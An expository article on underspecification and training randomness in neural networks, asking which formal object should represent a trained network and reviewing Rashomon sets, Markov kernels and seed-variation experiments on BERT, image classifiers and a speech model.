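# Underspecification and training randomness as obstacles to giving a trained neural network a fixed formal meaning

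## Trained networks, random seeds and formal meaning

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does well on example data. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data with the same settings usually produce different weights. The two networks can get the same score on a standard test and still behave differently on other kinds of input. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed this for systems in computer vision, medicine and language processing. The paper calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many such networks.

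This is a reliability problem for engineers, but it is also a problem of meaning for anyone who wants to prove something about a system that contains a network. A proof about software starts by representing each component as a mathematical object, and more than one object could represent a component produced by a random procedure.

### Weights, training and the seed

A network can be written as a function f(w, x), where x is the input and w is the list of weights. Each value of w gives a single input-output map f(w, ·), so f describes a family of maps. *Category Theory in Machine Learning* (Shiebler, Gavranović and Wilson, 2021) describes a model as a collection of maps indexed by weights, and training as a search for one index. Its example is a classifier that sorts images of 28 by 28 pixels into two classes. The classifier takes a list of 784 pixel values and outputs a number between 0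 and 1, which the user reads as a probability. Different weights can give the same map. For example, reordering a network's internal units changes w but none of the outputs. It is therefore more useful to track the map than the weights.

Training typically starts from random initial weights. It then goes through the data in a shuffled order and, after each small batch of examples, shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. The training pipeline is the whole arrangement: the data, the architecture of the network, the optimiser that makes the shifts and the rule for when to stop. A computer draws its "random" choices from an algorithm whose entire output follows from one starting number, the seed. With T for the rest of the pipeline and D for the data, then,

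w = T(s, D),

where s is the seed. If s is random, so is w, and the pipeline determines how probable each w is.

The initial weights and the data order each affect the result of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, varied between runs of small language models with 300 million weights, trained on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The standard deviation was 0.0082 across five runs in which both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the ranking of these numbers means little, but either source of randomness alone seems enough to produce most of the spread.

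The equation above also relies on the unstated assumption that nothing except s differs between runs. PolyPythias, a public collection of language models, shows how easily this assumption can fail. Its "weight-seed" models were supposed to share their data order with an original model, Pythia-160M, but start from different initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) compares the earliest saved copies and concludes that these models also had the original's initial weights, which makes them slightly perturbed repeats of the same run. Yet by the end of training, their weights were about as far from the original's as those of models with a different data order. A repeat with nominally the same random choices may therefore produce a different network, so for a theoretical argument it is safest to let s stand for everything that varies from run to run.

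Developers of large models rarely see this variation because they usually have only one draw of w. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, defines seed noise as the standard deviation of a score across several models trained with the same configuration and different seeds. Because training a large model many times costs too much, the paper proposes substituting the score's fluctuation across the last saved copies of the model from a single run.

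### What a held-out test certifies

The standard check on a trained network is the held-out test. The developer sets aside a random part of the data, trains on the rest, and measures the network's average error on the part it has never met. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, separate two quantities here. The empirical error is the average over the m test examples,

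(1/m) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the trained network, yᵢ is the correct answer for xᵢ and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong one. The expected error is the average penalty over the whole distribution from which the examples came. Nobody can observe it directly, and the test score serves as an estimate.

Freiesleben and Zezulka list the conditions under which the estimate is sound. The test data must be independent of the network, which rules out training on them. The examples must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there must be enough of them. Hoeffding's inequality shows how many are enough. If each answer counts as 0 (right) or 1 (wrong), the chance that the test score on m examples differs from the expected error by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 10,000 examples and ε = 0.02, that chance is less than one in a thousand.

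This is a strong guarantee, which D'Amour and colleagues describe as a contract about the network's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution. Because the guarantee is aggregate, a network with an expected error of 1% can still fail on every input of some type, provided that the type makes up no more than 1% of the data. The guarantee covers only in-distribution data, which come from the distribution that supplied the training examples, and not off-distribution data, which come from elsewhere. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accuracy numbers do not carry over from one dataset to another even when the datasets are similar, although the ranking of models often does.

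The test also does not identify the map, because it estimates only the expected error. Any two maps that agree on in-distribution inputs have the same expected error, even if they differ on other inputs.

### Why a proof needs a meaning for each part

In computer science, a semantics assigns a mathematical object, called a denotation, to each piece of program text. The approach is about as old as the field's interest in proving programs correct, and Scott and Strachey's monograph *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages* (1971) is one of its founding documents. The approach is useful because it is compositional, meaning that the denotation of a whole program follows from the denotations of its parts.

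*Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020) argues that questions about a random program only become precise once the program has a semantics. Its example is a program that sets x to 0 and then, while x is 0, replaces x with the result of a coin toss (0 or 1). One such question is whether this program halts, since there is no upper limit on how long it might run. The coin toss denotes a probability distribution with half its weight on each value. From this and the meaning of the loop, it follows that the program stops after exactly n tosses with probability 1/2ⁿ. These probabilities sum to 1, so the program halts with probability 1, after two tosses on average.

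The same applies to a system that contains a network. Suppose a network monitors a camera beside an industrial machine. For simplicity, let its input be 1 if a person is in the way and 0 if the area is clear, and let it output 1 for "person" and 0 for "clear". A relay receives this output and either stops the machine or leaves it running. A proof that the machine stops when a person is in the way combines an object that represents the network with one that represents the relay. It doesn't refer to the camera, the weights or the wiring. If the first object misdescribes the installed network, the proof can be valid and still not show that the real machine will stop.

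### Stochastic maps, composition and copying

Deterministic components can be modelled as ordinary functions and combined by substitution, with the output of one becoming the input to the next. A component with random behaviour can be modelled as a stochastic map, or Markov kernel, which gives each input a probability distribution over outputs. If k is a stochastic map, k(y|x) is the probability that it returns y on input x. For each x, these probabilities sum to 1 over all y. An ordinary function is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

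Networks fit this scheme readily. In *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories*, Cornish (2024) treats a network f(x, U) and its additional random input U as one kernel, where k(y|x) is the probability that f(x, U) equals y.

Suppose that the network beside the machine is noisy in this sense. It outputs 1 with probability 0.9 when a person is there and with probability 0.2 when the area is clear. The relay, h, stops the machine with probability 0.95 on receiving a 1, and trips by accident with probability 0.02 on receiving a 0. To find the behaviour of the two together, sum over the possible values of the signal between them:

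(h ∘ k)(z|x) = Σ h(z|y) · k(y|x), with the sum over y.

When a person is present, the machine stops with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.857. When the area is clear, it stops with probability 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.206. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the noise in the relay is independent of the noise in the network. *Markov Categories and Entropy* (Perrone, 2022) states explicitly that composition of kernels models devices whose sources of noise are independent.

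Systems also send one value to two places. The copy operation takes x and returns the pair (x, x), with no randomness of its own. It distinguishes deterministic maps from random ones. Given a kernel f and an input x, we can either run f once and copy the output, or copy the input and run f twice, independently. For the noisy network with a person present, the pairs of outputs are as follows.

| Pair of outputs | Run once, copy the output | Copy the input, run twice |
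|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The columns differ because f involves chance. If f returns 1 with probability p, the first procedure gives (1, 1) with probability p and the second with probability p². These are equal only when p is 0 or 1, which means the output of f is certain. *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (Fritz, 2019) defines a deterministic map as one for which the two procedures give the same distribution.

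Two written copies of a single die roll always match, while the results of two separate rolls match one time in six. Each entry has the same distribution in both cases, so only the joint distribution of the pair differs. Perrone measures randomness by the distance between the two joint distributions. Under one standard definition of distance, this equals the probability that two independent runs disagree, which is 5/6 for the die and 0.18 for the network in the table.

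Fritz's definition belongs to a larger framework, the theory of Markov categories, in which composition, copying and discarding are the basic operations and results follow from the algebraic rules they obey. Kernels are the main example. Another is multivalued functions, which record only whether an output is possible (1) or impossible (0) on a given input. They compose by the same formula as kernels, with 1 + 1 counted as 1. The framework can therefore also describe cases where we know which outputs are possible but have no probabilities for them.

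### Sampling noise and uncertainty about the network

The randomness of training is easy to confuse with the randomness of sampling. A language model takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token, and the surrounding software then usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities. This sampling randomness occurs at every use, even if the weights are known exactly, but the software can remove it by always taking the most probable token. The randomness of training occurred once, before use, and fixed the probabilities themselves, so switching off sampling does not remove it.

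Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains when the map is known, from epistemic uncertainty about which map is right. Here the epistemic uncertainty is about which of the possible networks training returned.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained language models from different seeds and compared the probabilities they assigned to the next token. They compared the probabilities directly rather than using sampled text, so sampling noise cannot explain any differences. Early in training, the models became sharply more alike, then sharply less alike. The larger models later slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones.

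On an unusual scene, the forecast before training might be that the machine's network will output 1 with probability one half. This could be because every network the pipeline could return is noisy on this scene and outputs 1 half the time. Or it could be because half of the seeds lead to a network that always outputs 1 there and the other half to one that always outputs 0. The forecast for a single use is the same in both cases. After installation, however, the first kind of network gives a mixture of answers when the scene recurs, while the second gives the same answer every time, because the seed fixed that answer during training.

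### Four candidate meanings

At least four kinds of object could serve as the denotation of a trained network. For simplicity, take networks without sampling noise.

- **A function:** the one map f(w, ·) given by the weights that training happened to return.
- **A stochastic map:** a kernel in which the probability of output y on input x is the probability that training returns a network with that output on that input.
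- **A distribution over maps:** a probability for each complete input-output map, so that one draw settles the answers to all inputs together.
- **A set of maps:** every map that the pipeline could return, with no probabilities attached.

If all training runs led to the same map, the choice would hardly matter, since the other three objects would carry the same information as the function. With an underspecified pipeline, the four objects carry different information. This raises the questions of which one a formal model should assign to the network, and whether a system that counts as safe under one assignment can count as unsafe under another.

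## What underspecification is

### The definition of F*

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of predictive risk, which is a map's expected error on the training distribution. Let F be the set of maps the architecture can express. F* is the subset of F whose members have nearly the lowest possible risk, so they perform about equally well on a held-out test. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different maps in F*.

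The paper compares this to a system of linear equations with fewer equations than unknowns. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and a program that returns x = 3 and y = 7 has chosen that solution by a rule that is not in the equation. Similarly, a pipeline that selects predictors only by their risk returns an arbitrary member of F*.

This does harm only if the members of F* behave differently on other distributions in a way that matters to the user. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, therefore describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. For example, a pipeline's networks might all classify ordinary photographs equally well but differ in how well they classify blurred ones.

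### Structural failure, overfitting and duplicate weights

A network can also fail in use because the wrong behaviour scores well on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the image does not show, so the marks carry real information and the predictor with the lowest risk has to use them. But when the network is used to help make the diagnosis, doctors have not yet marked the lesion. Every network trained well on such data will therefore have this defect, whatever its seed.

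In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a predictor with the right behaviour also has near-minimal risk, but the data give no reason to prefer it. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) give the example of images that show birds in nature and cars in cities. A network can label these equally well by the object's shape or by the background. Only images such as a bird in a street would distinguish the two rules. D'Amour and colleagues call this a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for data in which some combinations of conditions never occur. The practical sign of underspecification is that retrained networks vary in accuracy on the new inputs instead of all getting worse together.

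Underspecification differs from overfitting, which is a gap between a network's error on its training examples and its error on fresh examples from the same distribution. A held-out test detects overfitting, but every member of F* would pass that test. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction for language models in *Position*. Much of deep learning theory is about which of the networks that fit the training data will also have a low test loss. The paper argues that large language models have reached a stage where many different models would have the lowest possible test loss, so theorists should study what other properties the model produced by training has.

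Finally, F* is a set of maps, not of weights, so different weights that compute the same map add only one member to it. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) mentions that, besides reordering units, one can change the weights continuously without changing the map in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. For example, doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the map the same. Two copies of one map may respond differently to further training, but they make no difference while the weights stay fixed.

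### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew of the situation before it had this name. In 2001 Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses give contradictory but equally plausible accounts of a crime. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, presents underspecification as the same phenomenon under another name. The Rashomon set with tolerance ε contains every f in F for which

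L(f) ≤ L* + ε,

where L is the measured loss and L* is the lowest loss in F. For some simple kinds of model, a computer can list the whole set. Parikh cites a list of decision trees (flowcharts of questions about a case) for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. More than 1,000 trees came within 1% of the best performance, and they differed substantially in the variables they used.

*Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes a variant by Marx and colleagues that measures the tolerance from a chosen baseline model instead of the best one. Predictive multiplicity exists when some model in this set disagrees with the baseline on at least one input. The usual concern is its effect on individuals. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) gives the example of someone refused a loan that another model, just as good on average, would have approved.

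Teney and colleagues point out that work on predictive multiplicity covers in-distribution inputs, while underspecification concerns behaviour off-distribution. If every input has one correct answer, two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so two networks with an error of 1% each can disagree on at most 2% of in-distribution inputs. This limit does not apply off-distribution, because networks with a low test error can still have a high error there.

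### An epidemic with two possible peaks

The simplest example in D'Amour and colleagues' paper comes from epidemiology and contains no neural network. The SIR model divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. Its parameters are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious (so D is a duration here, not a dataset). The number of infected people changes at the rate

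dI/dt = β·(S/N)·I − I/D,

which is new infections minus recoveries. At the start nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation becomes dI/dt = (β − 1/D)·I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β or D.

A slow disease with β = 0.2 and D = 10 has the same growth rate as a fast one with β = 0.6 and D = 2, because 0.2 − 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.5 both equal 0.1 a day. In a city of a million people with ten infected on day 0, either disease would give about 200 infected on day 30.

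What happens later depends on the reproduction number R = βD, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. This is 2 for the slow disease and 1.2 for the fast one. Infections peak when S/N has fallen to 1/R, since each infected person then infects only one other on average. Solving the equations for I at that moment gives the share of the population infected at the peak:

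1 − (1 + ln R)/R.

| | Slow disease | Fast disease |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Infectious period D (days) | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reproduction number R | 2 | 1.2 |
| Share infected at the peak | 15.3% | 1.5% |

A hospital planner could not tell from the first month of data whether to prepare for about 153,000 or about 15,000 people infected at once.

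D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR model itself and then fitted β and D by gradient descent, so a wrong choice of model cannot explain their results. Some parameter values fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The initial value of D determined which forecast the fitting produced. The distribution of forecasts also changed substantially with the distribution from which they drew the initial values, so the spread of forecasts reflects the modeller's choice of that distribution as well as what the data leave undetermined.

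Epidemiologists handle this by using other evidence. For example, if studies of patients show that D is about 10, a growth rate of 0.1 implies that β is about 0.2.

### Random features and genetic scores

Neural networks are open to the same problem on a larger scale, since they often have more weights than there are training examples. D'Amour and colleagues analyse a simplified network called a random feature model,

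f(x) = θ · σ(Wx),

where W contains the weights of N hidden units, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and θ combines the units' outputs. Training leaves W at its random initial values and adjusts only θ. If N is at least the number of training examples, there are choices of θ that fit the data perfectly. The analysis takes the smallest of these, which is also the one that gradient descent reaches from a start at zero. θ then follows from W and the data, so W plays the part of the seed.

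Suppose we draw two matrices W independently and train a predictor with each. In the limit of very large networks and datasets, the two predictors have indistinguishable in-distribution error, yet as functions they are nearly as different as that error allows. If we then add the same small vector to every test input, chosen to raise one predictor's risk, that risk roughly triples, while the other predictor's risk hardly changes.

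This shift is a worst case, so the tripling is not an estimate of how a network will perform in ordinary use. But it shows that one cannot tell from in-distribution error which shifts are dangerous for which predictor. In the epidemic example, one pair of parameter values is correct and the difficulty is to find it, whereas every predictor here is vulnerable to some shift, and the random draw of W only determines which.

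The third example uses real data. A polygenic risk score is a linear formula that predicts a trait from a person's genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists sort them into clusters and use one variant to represent each cluster. The choice of variant has little effect on accuracy in the population that supplied the data. D'Amour and colleagues picked different representatives to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from records in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. All performed about equally well on held-out data from the mainly British training population.

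The predictors' performance varied far more on people outside that population. The rank correlation between their performance in the two groups was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20), where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. One of the 1,000 predictors used variants chosen by a standard software tool. It did slightly better than those with randomly chosen variants in the training population but no better outside it. Because the predictors differed in their variants and not in a training seed, this is evidence that F* can be large and varied even for linear models, but it doesn't show what changing the seed does. The next section covers experiments in which only the seed changed.

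### How near is near-equal?

D'Amour and colleagues give no numerical threshold for how similar the risks in F* must be, and related work uses several conventions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, allow a fixed margin below the best accuracy. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) uses a proportional margin, accepting a model if its risk is at most (1 + ε) times the lowest. It suggests choosing ε based on what is acceptable in practice, and mentions methods based on whether the models can be distinguished using the data.

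In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) compare models in pairs. They place two models in the same Rashomon set if their performance differs by no more than a threshold, and say that the pair exhibits multiplicity if their behaviour differs by more than a separate threshold. Having two thresholds is useful because it makes the modeller state which differences in behaviour matter. However, with pairwise comparison, a model can belong with each of two others that do not belong together. For example, with a performance threshold of 0.5 percentage points, a model with 1.4% error belongs with models at 1.0% and 1.8%, but those two do not belong with each other. Comparing every model with the best one avoids this problem.

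The margin can matter a good deal. Apicella and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of their settings and varied the margin from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. On a dataset of clothing images, nearly all the networks qualified even at small margins, whereas on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the number rose more gradually as the margin widened. The size of F*, the set of qualifying networks, was a poor guide to how much those networks disagreed. Varying only the initial weights often produced fewer qualifying networks than varying only the data order, but more disagreement among them.

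A wide margin also includes models that nobody would choose. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) proves that for a small fixed tolerance ε and a growing dataset, the average model in the Rashomon set is almost ε worse than the best. Most models in the set are therefore about that much worse, and a pipeline designed to reduce error may rarely return one of them.

D'Amour and colleagues check for this indirectly. If performance on new kinds of input closely follows the small differences in held-out performance, then F* is too permissive, and a developer could solve the problem by keeping the network with the best held-out score. The genetic scores pass this check easily, because the correlation between the two kinds of performance is only 0.135.

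Even a very strict margin generally doesn't remove the problem. Because risk is an average, a margin of ε leaves the best network's answers undetermined on any type of input that makes up less than ε of the data. If that type never occurs in the data, the answers are undetermined even with no margin. In the epidemic example, the differences are very small but not zero. On day 30 the two curves differ by about one infection in 200, which would be enough to tell them apart if case counts were perfect, but real counts have errors much larger than that.

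Reizinger and colleagues prove a related result for in-context learning, the ability of a language model to work out a task from examples in its prompt. They take an idealised distribution of texts, p, for which a perfect model would have this ability. For any ε above zero and any sufficiently long prompt, they construct a distribution q that is within ε of p but gives the wrong answer. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse q predicts texts from p than p itself does. To construct q, they copy p except on a few sequences that end like a prompt, where they swap the two most probable answers. Long prompts of this form are so rare that the change hardly affects the divergence. They prove that such a q exists, but not that training would find it.

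### Attempts to measure underspecification

Teney and colleagues propose a numerical degree of underspecification for problems with two classes. It is the volume of the largest group of models that meets two conditions, divided by the volume of the whole model family. All models in the group must have low training and validation error, and every pair must give different answers on almost all off-distribution inputs. These inputs must be plausible, such as natural photographs rather than arbitrary grids of pixels. Without that restriction, they note, virtually every model would count as severely underspecified.

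Taken literally, this definition is too strict. When there are only two possible answers, three models cannot all disagree on the same input, so the group can have at most two members. Two models have no volume in a continuous family, so the degree would always be zero. A usable version would have to require less disagreement. In their experiments, Teney and colleagues instead train several models at once and add terms to the training objective that push the models to rely on different, but still natural, features of the input. They use the number of models they can train successfully this way as the indicator.

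They tried this on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. In the training data, any one of the four predicts the label. A model trained in the ordinary way used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% on a test where the digit still predicted the label, but about 50% (chance) on tests where only the house number or only the vehicle did. With eight models and the additional terms, followed by some further training, the best model for each picture reached 99.7% (digit), 90.9% (house number), 81.4% (garment) and 67.4% (vehicle).

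The collages show that F* is ambiguous. At least four quite different rules fit the data, but the ordinary pipeline produced the same one each time. The problem is therefore badly underspecified if F* means every low-risk map in the family, but may hardly be underspecified at all if F* means only the maps that this pipeline could return. The narrower reading is the relevant one for a formal model of a component that a known pipeline produced. It is also fragile, since changing the training objective was enough to produce the other rules. Retraining with new seeds samples only the narrower set, and D'Amour and colleagues treat such samples as a conservative indicator, not a full exploration.

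Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) object in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning* that D'Amour and colleagues measure only the variation in total accuracy, which can conceal disagreement. Two networks that are each right on 60% of blurred images could disagree on as many as 80% of them if they make their mistakes on different images. The criticism is right about accuracy but a little harsh, because some tests in the original paper compare a network's outputs on matched inputs. Heljakka and colleagues instead take the standard deviation of the networks' predictions on each input and average it over the inputs. This measure suits the question of meaning better because it compares the networks' input-output maps one input at a time.

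### Whether more data shrinks F*

More data of the same kind solves part of the problem. A finite sample cannot distinguish models whose risks differ slightly, and Parikh calls the resulting variety statistical multiplicity. It shrinks as the sample grows. Other multiplicity would remain even with unlimited data, because the models agree on everything that the training distribution can produce. (Parikh calls this "structural", which is not the structural failure of the skin-lesion network.)

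Reizinger and colleagues demonstrate the lasting kind of underspecification with small language models trained on strings such as aabb and aaabbb. These strings obey two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa already breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero in the training distribution. A model could still obey the first rule by adding two b's, but the test loss is the same whether or not it does. After ordinary training, models made the numbers equal in 43.7% of such cases, averaged over 20 seeds. Two other models, one given extra training towards this behaviour and one against it, reached the same test loss but differed greatly in how often they made the numbers equal. More strings from the same source could not have determined how a model should complete these prompts. Since untrained models scored zero, the 43.7% also suggests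 that training favours some members of F* over others.

Broader data help when they include cases on which the candidates disagree. Enough pictures of birds in streets would rule out classification by background. In the epidemic example, β and D become distinguishable once the susceptible population has fallen noticeably, but by then the forecast is less useful. Teney and colleagues list several kinds of data that can help, including data from several environments and counterfactual examples, but argue that simply scaling up data and architectures does not supply the missing assumptions.

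The history of the field gives some support to this. Predictions became more accurate through the use of larger families of models, which turned out to contain many more ways of predicting well. The problem therefore did not fade as accuracy improved, although D'Amour remarks that one might have expected it to. However, a broad training set makes many formerly off-distribution inputs ordinary, and F* does shrink for those inputs. Behaviour stays open on inputs that are still rare or absent.

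Heljakka and colleagues doubt that this process can ever be complete. They argue that the word "underspecification" wrongly implies that a full specification is possible, because each improvement to a pipeline deals only with problems already observed. This seems right for a general-purpose network, which could receive almost any input. Their objection is weaker for a single stated requirement, such as stopping a machine whenever a person is in the way. Even then, the developer would need data or assumptions that cover every kind of scene the camera might capture.

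## Experiments in which equally accurate networks diverge on new kinds of input

Nobody can list the members of F* for a large network, so researchers sample the set, usually by running one pipeline several times and comparing the resulting networks.

### The retraining protocol

In each of their deep-learning experiments, D'Amour and colleagues trained several networks with one pipeline, changing only the seed or, in a few cases, another small detail. They confirmed that the networks had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to probe behaviour that the held-out score does not measure.

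Some stress tests split the ordinary test data into subgroups, such as patients with different skin types, and measure accuracy in each. Others use new kinds of data, such as blurred photographs or images from another camera. A third kind changes a single detail of an input, such as replacing "a man" with "a woman" in a sentence, and checks how the output changes.

Stress-test scores normally vary somewhat, so D'Amour and colleagues check three things before they attribute the variation to underspecification. First, they compare the spread in stress-test scores with either the spread in held-out scores or the differences between rival architectures. Second, they check whether held-out performance predicts stress-test performance, as with the genetic scores. Third, they check whether the differences between networks are systematic. Two networks might make the same number of errors in different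 places by chance, or one might process the new inputs in a consistently different way.

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports an influential early experiment of this kind. BERT is a language model that developers adapt to a task by fine-tuning, a short second round of training on examples of that task. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned it 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

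On 9,815 held-out pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two networks gave the same answer on 93.1% of the pairs. All 100 were right on the same 6,526 pairs and wrong on the same 526.

The stress test was HANS, a dataset that exposes certain shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This often works, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%. HANS has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and a network that scores 0% is therefore applying the shortcut every time. The range was wider, from 4% to 76%, on pairs such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "the doctors saw the manager".

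The networks' scores did not vary this widely on much of HANS. Nearly all networks did well where the shortcut gives the right answer. On passive sentences, such as "the student was stopped by the doctor" followed by "the student stopped the doctor", no network scored above 4%. This failure comes from the pipeline rather than the seed, so a developer would find it by testing any one of the networks. But testing a single network is misleading on the swapped sentences, because the developer might conclude that BERT ignores word order or that it partly understands it, depending on the run.

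### Photographs, retinas and pretraining

D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, all from the same starting point. They stress-tested the networks on artificially corrupted versions of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets.

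| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 networks) | BiT (30 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks should differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, which for ResNet-50 is about half a percentage point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. The spread depends heavily on the type of corruption, and changes in brightness increased it only a little.

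ImageNet accuracy poorly predicted accuracy on the corrupted images. All the 95% confidence intervals for the correlation included zero, although with 30 or 50 networks the intervals are wide enough that a modest correlation is still possible. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation for BiT was 0.47 (interval 0.13 to 0.71), so choosing the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy would have helped a little.

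The ObjectNet results also support the objection by Heljakka and colleagues that accuracy can conceal disagreement. The standard deviation of the ResNet-50 networks' accuracy was only 0.2 points, yet two of them gave different labels to 50.9% of the images on average. On ordinary ImageNet images, they disagreed on 16.0%, or 24.5% for the classes that also appear in ObjectNet. Some of the disagreement on ObjectNet results from low accuracy, since two networks that are both wrong can easily choose different wrong labels. But the networks also shared some mistakes. Each was right on only about 26% of the images and a pair agreed on 49%, so the pair must have chosen the same wrong label on at least 23%. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the spread in accuracy with the spread expected if errors were distributed among the networks at random. The observed spread was clearly larger on ObjectNet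 (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50) but not on ordinary images (p = 0.203).

A medical example is closer to the situation of a user who installs a network and later changes the equipment used with it. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The training images came from four types of camera, and the stress-test images came from a fifth. The networks' ability to rank diseased eyes above healthy ones varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The stress test had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks also had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match the actual frequency of disease) on each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the fifth.

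A similar experiment with photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. The accuracy of ten networks varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but the extra variation was hard to attribute to small samples in only one type (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues also repeated BERT's pretraining, the long first stage that McCoy and colleagues had held constant. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On one task, rating how similar two sentences are, all 100 networks did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. To test for gender stereotypes, they measured whether a network rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many occupations. The correlation between these ratings and the real proportion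 of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, networks from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other in how strongly they relied on gender. The effects of randomness in pretraining can therefore survive fine-tuning.

### A speech model with nearly identical test scores

The largest contrast in recent work comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) studied Granite-Speech-2B, a language model with an audio encoder that lets it transcribe recordings. Using six seeds, they trained its adapter components further on 460 hours of audio from LibriSpeech, a collection of read English. All runs started from the same released weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network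 during training.

The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The six networks' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings. The network with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice.

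Common Voice is also harder, and higher error rates leave more room for variation, so Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on the easy part of LibriSpeech, 4.7% on its hard part and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty thus accounts for some of the increase, but the change of source seems to matter more.

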